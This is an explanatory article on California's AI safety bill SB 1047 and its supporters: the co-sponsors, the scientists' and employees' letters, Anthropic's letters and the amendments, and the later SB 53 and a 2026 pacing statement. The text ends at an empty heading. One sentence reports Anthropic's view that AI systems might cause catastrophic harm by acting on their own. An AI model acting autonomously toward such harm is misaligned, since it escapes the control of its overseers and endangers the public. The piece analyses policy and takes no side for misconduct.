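# The supporters of California's SB 1047: co-sponsors, scientists, AI company employees, Anthropic, Elon Musk and the public

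## The bill and the three organisations that sponsored it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its formal name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

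The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", broadly those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol (SSP) that included tests for dangerous capabilities. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more, or comparably grave harms. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have sued violators, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

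The Senate approved an early version 32–1 in May. A committee of the Assembly, the lower house, narrowed the bill in August, and the Assembly passed it 49–15 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the changes 29–9 the next day, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Newsom said he objected to the bill because it covered models based only on their size and cost. Smaller models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also criticises the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Many supporters did not believe him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who printed the veto message in full, pointed out that Newsom had warned only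 weeks earlier of a "chilling effect" on small developers, a concern that is hard to reconcile with wanting a broader bill.

In California a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill, helps to draft it and lobbies for it. (Legislators who join the author are called coauthors, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* lists three senators who did so.) The co-sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, according to both the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The sponsors' own testimony is the best evidence of who contributed what. Scott Alexander tells a much fuller story of the campaign on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but he relies on anonymous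 sources who supported the bill, as he did.

### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit that researches ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and the CAIS Action Fund is its lobbying arm. Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who founded CAIS, and Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, spoke for it.

Wiener approached the sponsors. Calvin told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the senator had become interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco who were already thinking about it. Wiener then put out an "intent bill", a statement of aims without detailed provisions, and looked for organisations to help turn it into a full law. Hendrycks recalls in *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* that Wiener approached them "last winter" (2023–24) and asked for technical suggestions and co-sponsorship.

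The fund mainly contributed technical drafting. Calvin said all three co-sponsors worked on putting "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. AI companies had already promised, to the White House and later at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for serious risks, and the bill would attach legal consequences to failing to test. Calvin thought the result "remarkably modest". It left out developer licensing, strict liability (liability without fault) and testing by the government itself, all of which some people in AI safety wanted.

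Accounts differ on how much of the text came from the fund. In *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2024) credits Hendrycks with a "big role" in the drafting. The technology outlet Pirate Wires (2024) said the Action Fund had effectively written the bill. Calvin had said on another podcast that May that the fund advised, while Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

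The successive drafts support Calvin's account, at least for the text that passed. The March 2024 version relied on a "positive safety determination", in which a developer certified under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities in its model. By the end of August, a duty to take reasonable care, a standard from ordinary negligence law, had replaced it. In between, the Assembly's privacy committee had proposed amendments that reshaped the planned oversight body and added compulsory outside audits. The sponsors may well have influenced some of these changes, but a bill that changed this much in committee was not the work of one outside author.

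### The Gray Swan dispute

On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a possible conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that made tools for testing the safety of AI models and that had launched publicly the same week. The bill he was promoting would require large developers to test their models and hire auditors. Pirate Wires argued that he might therefore profit from a market he had helped to create, and that his company might end up setting the standards regulators used to judge whether a model was safe.

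Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm such as PwC performs, in which the auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would do but doesn't assess the quality of its testing. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer these audits. Pirate Wires called this "unclear at best", because such an auditor would still need test data, which Gray Swan's product Shade could produce.

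The bill's text partly supports each side. It required auditors to assess compliance and internal controls, much as Hendrycks said. But it also required every SSP to contain a testing procedure, which could have brought business to any firm with good testing tools, including Gray Swan. The drafting history does not support the idea that the bill was designed around Gray Swan. The March version called for developers to get audits only "as appropriate", and the Assembly committee's amendments added the compulsory outside audit in June.

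On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. The divestment removed his financial stake, though an unpaid adviser can still have influence. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When he became an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI in November 2024, Hendrycks said he again held no equity and that the post paid $12 a year, compared with $1 from xAI.

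Pirate Wires also reported that CAIS, the research organisation, had received around $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a leading cause. The article identifies no grant to the CAIS Action Fund or for work on the bill. The funding helps explain why opponents saw SB 1047 as one movement's project, though that description fits the Action Fund better than it fits the other two sponsors.

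### Economic Security California Action and CalCompute

Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, is the California arm of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wants the public to share widely in the gains from AI. Alexander, who writes from inside the AI safety movement, jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". The group's director, Teri Olle, came to the bill concerned about market power.

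In her statement in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, she argued that a handful of corporations dominated AI and that a public cloud, CalCompute, would open the field to others. She did not mention bioweapons or cyberattacks. CalCompute was a publicly run cluster of computers that startups, researchers and community groups could use to take part in building large AI systems.

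According to Alexander, Olle's organisation came up with CalCompute, and "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with that of the safety groups. The first claim fits the public record, since CalCompute was in the bill from its introduction and Olle was the co-sponsor who spoke for it. Alexander's account of the deal is a guess, which he prefaces with "apparently".

The plan for CalCompute shrank as the bill advanced. In the spring, the bill required the state's Department of Technology to create the cluster. The final version required only that a consortium design a framework for one, and only if a later budget paid for it. Another economic measure, requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, was still in the bill in June but not in the version that passed. Olle continued to support the bill, and by the Assembly vote her public case for it had widened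 to include holding "Big Tech accountable".

### Encode Justice, the actors and the unions

Encode Justice, which now calls itself Encode, brought young supporters to the bill. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15. Alexander quotes a description of it as a mass movement of a thousand young people across every inhabited continent, but Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, counted only three full-time employees, not including Revanur, who was still at college.

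Revanur welcomed the bill at its introduction as a protection for "our generation and future generations". Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, spoke in support of it at the floor votes and again after the veto, when he said that young people should not inherit a world that bears the damage AI causes. Calvin says Encode was one of the groups that worked on the bill's text, though neither he nor Revanur attributes a specific provision to it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, credits Encode with recruiting more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers.

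A broad coalition supported the bill by the time of the veto. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release by the co-sponsors, lists SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the state's labour federation. It also lists the National Organization for Women, the family group Parents Together, the Latino Community Foundation, several AI startups and more than 180 artists, most of them from Hollywood. More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill.

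Ball thought the bill's broad support had a drawback. In a passage that Alexander reproduces, he wrote that many of the actors knew little about catastrophic risk from AI. Some, he said, dismissed the possibility altogether but backed the bill because they disliked AI and would support anything that hurt it. He warned that a safety movement relying on such allies might become the anti-AI movement its opponents already thought it was. He proposed that its members instead split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules or whistleblower protections, and look for agreement on one of them.

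Alexander concedes part of the factual point. SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom gave him the impression that the union would support almost any bill against AI because it feared for its members' voices and jobs. But a later open letter from performers showed more specific interest in risks to human survival, and a few people in the industry, including the director Adam McKay, struck him as real allies. His main reply is that political allies need not agree on everything, and that supporters had already weakened the bill, only for large technology companies to ignore the concessions. He thought Ball needed to show that some group of opponents would come round if the bill were weakened slightly more.

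### After the veto

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was a rough test of that argument. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California design workable rules. The resulting working group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote its recommendations into SB 53. The new bill was narrower; it let companies decide how to manage catastrophic risk but required them to disclose what they were doing.

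The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a lighter bill than SB 1047. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The bill protected certain employees who reported dangers and revived the consortium to plan CalCompute. It did not require outside audits, and its maximum penalty was $1 million, whereas SB 1047 had tied penalties to the cost of training the model. The Senate voted 37–0 for it and the Assembly 45–7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Encode told CalMatters, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that the governor's office had helped shape the last amendments. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

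Ball had been right that a bill made of the less contested pieces could become law. Alexander had also been right to doubt the opposition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 as it had opposed SB 1047, and the state Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet would not support the bill unless the Legislature amended it further.

Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project. Olle again argued for CalCompute, now as "a public option for cloud computing". The CAIS Action Fund is not among the listed sponsors, but some of its experience with SB 1047 carried over because Calvin had moved to Encode, where he was vice president of state affairs and general counsel by July 2025 (Encode, 2025).

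In August 2025, while the Legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode also received one. OpenAI was in litigation with Musk over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting some of Musk's arguments. In the subpoena, OpenAI requested Calvin's private communications about SB 53. It also requested documents on any role Musk had played in founding Encode, according to reporting reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

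Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill before publicly accusing OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a routine part of litigation and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its commercial competitors. That explains the questions about Musk, but it is a weaker explanation for the demand for correspondence about a state bill that OpenAI was itself lobbying to change. Encode declined to hand anything over, saying that Musk does not fund it, and Calvin told Goldman in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded since. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

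Encode then turned to how companies were complying with the new law. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Calvin, still at Encode, rejected OpenAI's interpretation and said the company would not admit it had failed to follow its plan.

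## The letters from scientists and AI company employees

On 7 August 2024, while SB 1047 was waiting for a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature to support the bill. Bengio and Hinton are computer scientists who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in their field. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, founded Creative Commons, which offers free copyright licences.

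Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation", mainly because it would not require developers to get a licence or anyone's permission to train or release a model, would let them assess their own risks, and would not hold them strictly liable for a catastrophe. The professors thought this was very light regulation for a technology that might help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and they saw a real possibility of such dangers appearing "within years, rather than decades".

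The professors' letter predates the August amendments, so it described a stronger bill than the one Newsom vetoed. That version still included the Frontier Model Division and, as TIME reported, a duty to provide "reasonable assurances" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The professors warned that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", but did not say which measures they considered basic. At least two of them still supported the bill after the amendments. In early September Lessig joined a group of academics who conceded that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Hinton signed a statement by AI company employees a few days later.

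Opponents said the bill would hold back innovation and drive startups out of California. The professors' best reply was that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. A company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

Their reply about startups was weaker. They pointed out that only the largest startups could afford to train a covered model, but opponents were also worried about startups that build on other companies' free models. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they feared being responsible for everything others did with them. A startup that never came near the threshold could then lose a model it relied on. Wiener had already amended the bill to limit this risk.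 The amended bill did not require developers to be able to shut down a model that had left their control, and it reduced their liability once someone else had significantly modified the model.

The professors would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended "Chevron deference", under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Its end made it harder for agencies to regulate AI under existing statutes. The professors wrote that California had led the country on green energy and consumer privacy and could do so again. They noted that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers".

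### Should companies mind being accountable for "science fiction"?

Some investors had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The professors replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not object to being accountable for mitigating them.

This argument works for liability after a catastrophe. A company certain that its model could never help kill thousands of people should expect to pay nothing under a law that makes it pay only if that happens. But most of the duties in SB 1047 applied whether or not anything went wrong. A developer who thought the risk absurd would still have had to write an SSP and pay for a yearly audit.

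Opponents made this point about earlier versions of the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected to the cost of following safety guidance from several sources and to the fees that would fund the Frontier Model Division. Jess Miers, a lawyer quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, complained that developers would have to invest heavily in compliance and monitoring long before they knew whether their products were viable.

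The argument is even weaker if the state can sue before any harm has occurred, because the state then has to act on its own estimate of the danger. A company that considers the danger imaginary may reasonably fear officials who believe it is real. Even Anthropic, which takes catastrophic risk seriously, objected to this power.

The professors gave a better reply elsewhere in their letter, where they pointed out that large developers had already promised to take many of the measures in the bill. For a company that intended to keep those promises, the extra cost would mostly have come from proving that it had kept them, along with the risk of a lawsuit if it had not.

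### The scientists who disagreed

Other prominent researchers opposed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thought fears of an AI catastrophe were greatly exaggerated and objected to using them to justify regulating research and development. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued that safety depends on how people use a model, so lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Newsom made a similar complaint in his veto message. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

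Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued against the bill in Fortune in early August. She thought it would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, discourage open-source releases, and hurt universities and small companies most. She wanted government to approach AI with a "moonshot mentality."

Bengio (2024) replied to her in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* on 15 August, the day the Appropriations Committee was due to decide on the bill. He agreed with her about the moonshot and also preferred federal rules, but thought a moonshot needed strict safety procedures. He wrote that society already regulates cars, electrical appliances and buildings, and does not let drug or aircraft companies "grade their own homework".

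That comparison doesn't fit SB 1047 well. In the same article, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, which is close to letting them grade their own homework. The bill differed in that auditors and the Attorney General could have held developers to their plans, but developers would still have designed the tests.

Bengio gave a more substantial answer on open source, citing an openly released model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could recall the model once it was out. He acknowledged that developers of much more advanced open models would not find compliance a "trivial box-checking exercise". He and Li largely agreed that the bill would deter developers from releasing powerful models openly. Li thought this would damage research, while Bengio thought it would be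 the right result for some future models. Bengio's example also poses a problem for Ng's position, because regulators may have no practical way to control a model's applications once it is public.

Scientists on both sides had connections to the political fight. TIME noted that Li's new startup, valued at $1 billion, had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. LeCun worked for a company that opposed it. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article. These connections are a reason to judge the arguments on their merits rather than count the famous names on each side, but they don't refute anyone's argument.

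### The former OpenAI employees

AI company employees influenced the bill before any of them wrote in support of it. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about dangers from AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many risks from AI were not yet regulated. That month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a quotation from the letter and recommended stronger protections, which Wiener added. The bill would have let employees report a model capable of critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner even if their employer had broken no law. The four professors strongly endorsed these protections. Meta, Microsoft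 and Google barely mentioned them in their long letters against the bill.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the June signatories, had resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier that year. In late August, just after OpenAI came out against the bill, he and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to Newsom and the legislative leaders. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), they said they had joined OpenAI to make its technology safe and had left because they no longer trusted it to do so. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition.

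As evidence, they listed incidents involving OpenAI. The company had required departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. It had suffered a serious security breach and had dismissed a colleague of theirs partly for raising security concerns. GPT-4 had gone into use in India before OpenAI's safety procedures allowed. They also quoted Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems and said on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They accepted that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but attributed that to the weakness of existing systems rather than to the companies' precautions.

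In 2022, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Kokotajlo told CalMatters that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system was large enough for the bill to cover. OpenAI would therefore have had no duty under the bill to follow an SSP for a model it had built by 2022. An employee might still have qualified for whistleblower protection, but only by reporting a risk of critical harm, and a small unapproved release does not obviously amount to that. The incident better supports Kokotajlo's more general point that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own rules.

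The two men's other main argument was that OpenAI was being inconsistent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation, and the company had already promised to do most of what SB 1047 required. They saw OpenAI's opposition to the bill as a reason to doubt those promises. They also noted that OpenAI had once warned it might leave the European Union because of the AI Act but had not left. Unlike the four professors, they wrote after the August amendments. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested but contrasted its willingness to negotiate with what they called OpenAI's fearmongering.

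OpenAI said it strongly disagreed with Saunders and Kokotajlo's description of its position, according to TechCrunch's report *Disappointed but not surprised*. It pointed to bills in Congress that it had endorsed and argued that the safety of frontier AI was a federal matter because it was important to national security and competitiveness. Saunders and Kokotajlo had anticipated this argument. They wrote that the federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers, and that if Congress ever passed a serious law, it could override California's. OpenAI had separately said that its policies protected employees' right to raise concerns, including with government agencies, and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms for departing staff.

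### The statement of 9 September

By 9 September the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, and a much larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a short statement asking him to sign it. They said the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place.

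The signatories of the employees' letter included Hinton, who used to work at Google; Leike, who had moved to Anthropic; Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah; Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI; Kokotajlo; and Saunders. Axios reported around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard finding that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill. Nineteen of the 37 were at Google DeepMind.

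These numbers cannot show what AI company employees as a whole thought, because the signatories were self-selected and people who cared about catastrophic risk were the most likely to sign. The 19 names from Google DeepMind were less than one per cent of its thousands of staff. Not signing is not evidence of opposition either, since many employees may have had no view or may not have wanted to disagree with their employer in public. About two-thirds of the signatories did not have to disagree with their employer, because they had left the companies that opposed the bill or worked for one that was not fighting it. The count also overlaps with the other letters, so adding the scientists to the employees would count Hinton twice.

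The 37 are the most informative signatories because they had something to lose by signing, and their signatures show that the companies' opposition did not reflect a consensus among their own staff. The statement's second claim, that testing is feasible, also deserves some weight. The AI Alliance, an industry group, had called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible", and people who build and test these models are well placed to judge that. But their agreement does not show whether the bill's penalties and audits were well designed.

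### What they have signed since

In 2025, all four professors supported another Californian bill, SB 813, which would have allowed the Attorney General to accredit private bodies, called multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations, to write safety standards for AI and assess developers against them. Developers who chose to take part would have gained certain legal protections. The letter of support, dated 17 April and published by the non-profit Fathom (2025), has 21 signatories, including Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that had opposed SB 1047.

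The professors' support for a voluntary scheme is surprising, because eight months earlier they had called a compulsory one the bare minimum and written that the public could not simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments. But SB 813 was not weaker in every respect, since independent experts would have helped to set its standards, whereas each developer would have written its own SSP under SB 1047. The signatories also said they disagreed among themselves about what other policies were needed.

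The employees' next big statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had ten times as many signatories. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, it appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 names; it passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make the technology advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

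The 2026 signatories' request is very different from SB 1047. The bill would have put enforceable duties on particular companies and dealt with the danger from each model. The signatories are concerned with the speed of the whole industry, but they ask for no duty on any company and do not call for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the option of slowing down later, with outside verification so that no company has to do it alone. They also address the federal government, which OpenAI had said in 2024 should set such rules.

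Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the 2026 statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their endorsement helps to explain why so many more people signed than in 2024, when OpenAI employees who signed were contradicting their company. Leike and Olah signed both times. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and by then worked at OpenAI, signed the 2026 statement and said that failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent.

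Even so, only a small minority of staff signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a tally that puts signatories at 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, based on workforce sizes estimated from LinkedIn. Many people were still wary of attaching their names to a request their own chief executives supported. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

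Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it badly understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that it was softer than the situation warranted, but he thought it had to be to get so many senior people to sign. The list is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want preparations for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that they would support a specific law with penalties, as the smaller group did in 2024.

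One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government became involved. Senator Scott Wiener and four other state legislators made a similar request in September 2026, when they called on the leading companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it, according to Wiener's office. The legislators said the agreement should not replace state or federal law.

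## Anthropic's letters and Elon Musk's endorsement

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude, wrote as a developer that SB 1047 would have regulated, while the scientists and employees wrote as individuals. It sent one letter before the August amendments and one after, and its opinion of the bill improved considerably between the two.

### The first letter

On 23 July 2024 Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) called its position "support if amended". The company did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the Legislature made every change it asked for. If the Legislature made only some of the changes, Anthropic "may or may not" support the bill.

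Anthropic agreed with the bill's purpose. It thought AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, through misuse or by acting on their own, and that the market gave companies too little reason to prevent it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was already much like the safety and security protocol the bill called for, and the company had applied it to two product launches. It considered such a framework a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

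Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July version, a developer's tests had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could seek large penalties if the tests fell short, even if the model had caused no harm. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to set such standards. Its own leaders had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a new state agency with no experience building advanced models might well demand the wrong precautions.

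Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence. Developers would have to write and publish an SSP, but they would decide what went into it. Until something went wrong, the state would mostly check that a developer had published its plan and was telling the truth about following it. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause the harm.

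To justify that last step, Anthropic compared AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have stopped it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look into catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

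Anthropic also hoped to win over people who doubted the danger, because its proposal would let them choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". A weak point in the proposal is that other people would share the peril. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it least from causing the largest harms.

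### What the August amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The table compares six of Anthropic's demands with the bill's final text from the California Legislature.

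| Provision | What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Mostly granted: the Division went, but the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Pre-harm enforcement | Limit it to missing or unimplemented SSPs, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted: developers faced the main penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order over any violation |
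| Uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Delete it | Granted |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Delete them, because federal rules already covered this | Refused |
| Whistleblower scope | Protect only developers' own employees, and only when they report false statements or failures to follow the SSP | Mostly refused: staff could report any unreasonable risk of critical harm, and contractors' staff kept their protection |
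| Incident reports within 72 hours | Allow 15 days | Refused |

Anthropic also got several smaller changes. The bill no longer mentioned perjury. Developers would publish a redacted SSP, and a court could consider the quality of the SSP when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The committee also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists binding rules for auditors, which had been guidance, and penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The amendments also required developers to publish their audit reports, with redactions.

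In one respect, the amendments weakened the bill more than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a developer that published no SSP or lied about its SSP. Under the final text, the Attorney General could ask a court to order such a developer to comply, but generally could not seek a civil penalty unless the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

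### The second letter

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). That description fits the table. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this".

Amodei listed three benefits of the bill. First, it would make developers be more honest about their safety plans. Some still had none, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Second, it would make developers partly responsible for foreseeable misuse of their models, with their liability depending on the quality of their SSPs. Third, it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models.

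In describing the first benefit, Amodei wrote that the details of an SSP would be up to the company. That was only partly true, because the final text listed nine things every SSP had to do, including setting out a testing procedure and the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down. Developers had a good deal of freedom in how they met these requirements, but less than Anthropic had asked for in July.

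Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about how the state could enforce the bill before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency's safety guidance would not be binding, but its rules for auditors would be, and auditors would check developers against the whole bill, including its general duty of reasonable care. Officials could therefore dictate safety measures through the audits. Amodei did not expect this, but thought the wording was ambiguous enough to worry about. He called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach". He also noted that the bill still contained the identity checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower provisions. He thought all of this would probably be manageable if the state implemented the law sensibly.

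In his letter, Amodei listed the bill's pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision, but did not endorse the bill or ask him to sign it. He also gave advice on regulating AI "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". He blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition to it, saying they had realised too late the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens. Withholding an endorsement was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic had promised support only if the Legislature accepted every amendment. When the Assembly passed the bill a week after Amodei's letter, Anthropic pointed to that letter and declined to comment further, although some of its staff later signed the employees' statement in their own names.

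Some of the press made the letter sound more supportive than it was. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support" for the amended bill, though it also quoted Amodei's doubts. Nidumolu, reporting for Reuters, quoted both Anthropic's verdict on the bill and its uncertainty. Among the sponsors, Hendrycks cited the letter in TIME without calling it an endorsement. He used Anthropic's warning about how soon the risks might arrive to answer critics who thought the risks were imaginary.

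### Did Anthropic improve the bill or weaken it?

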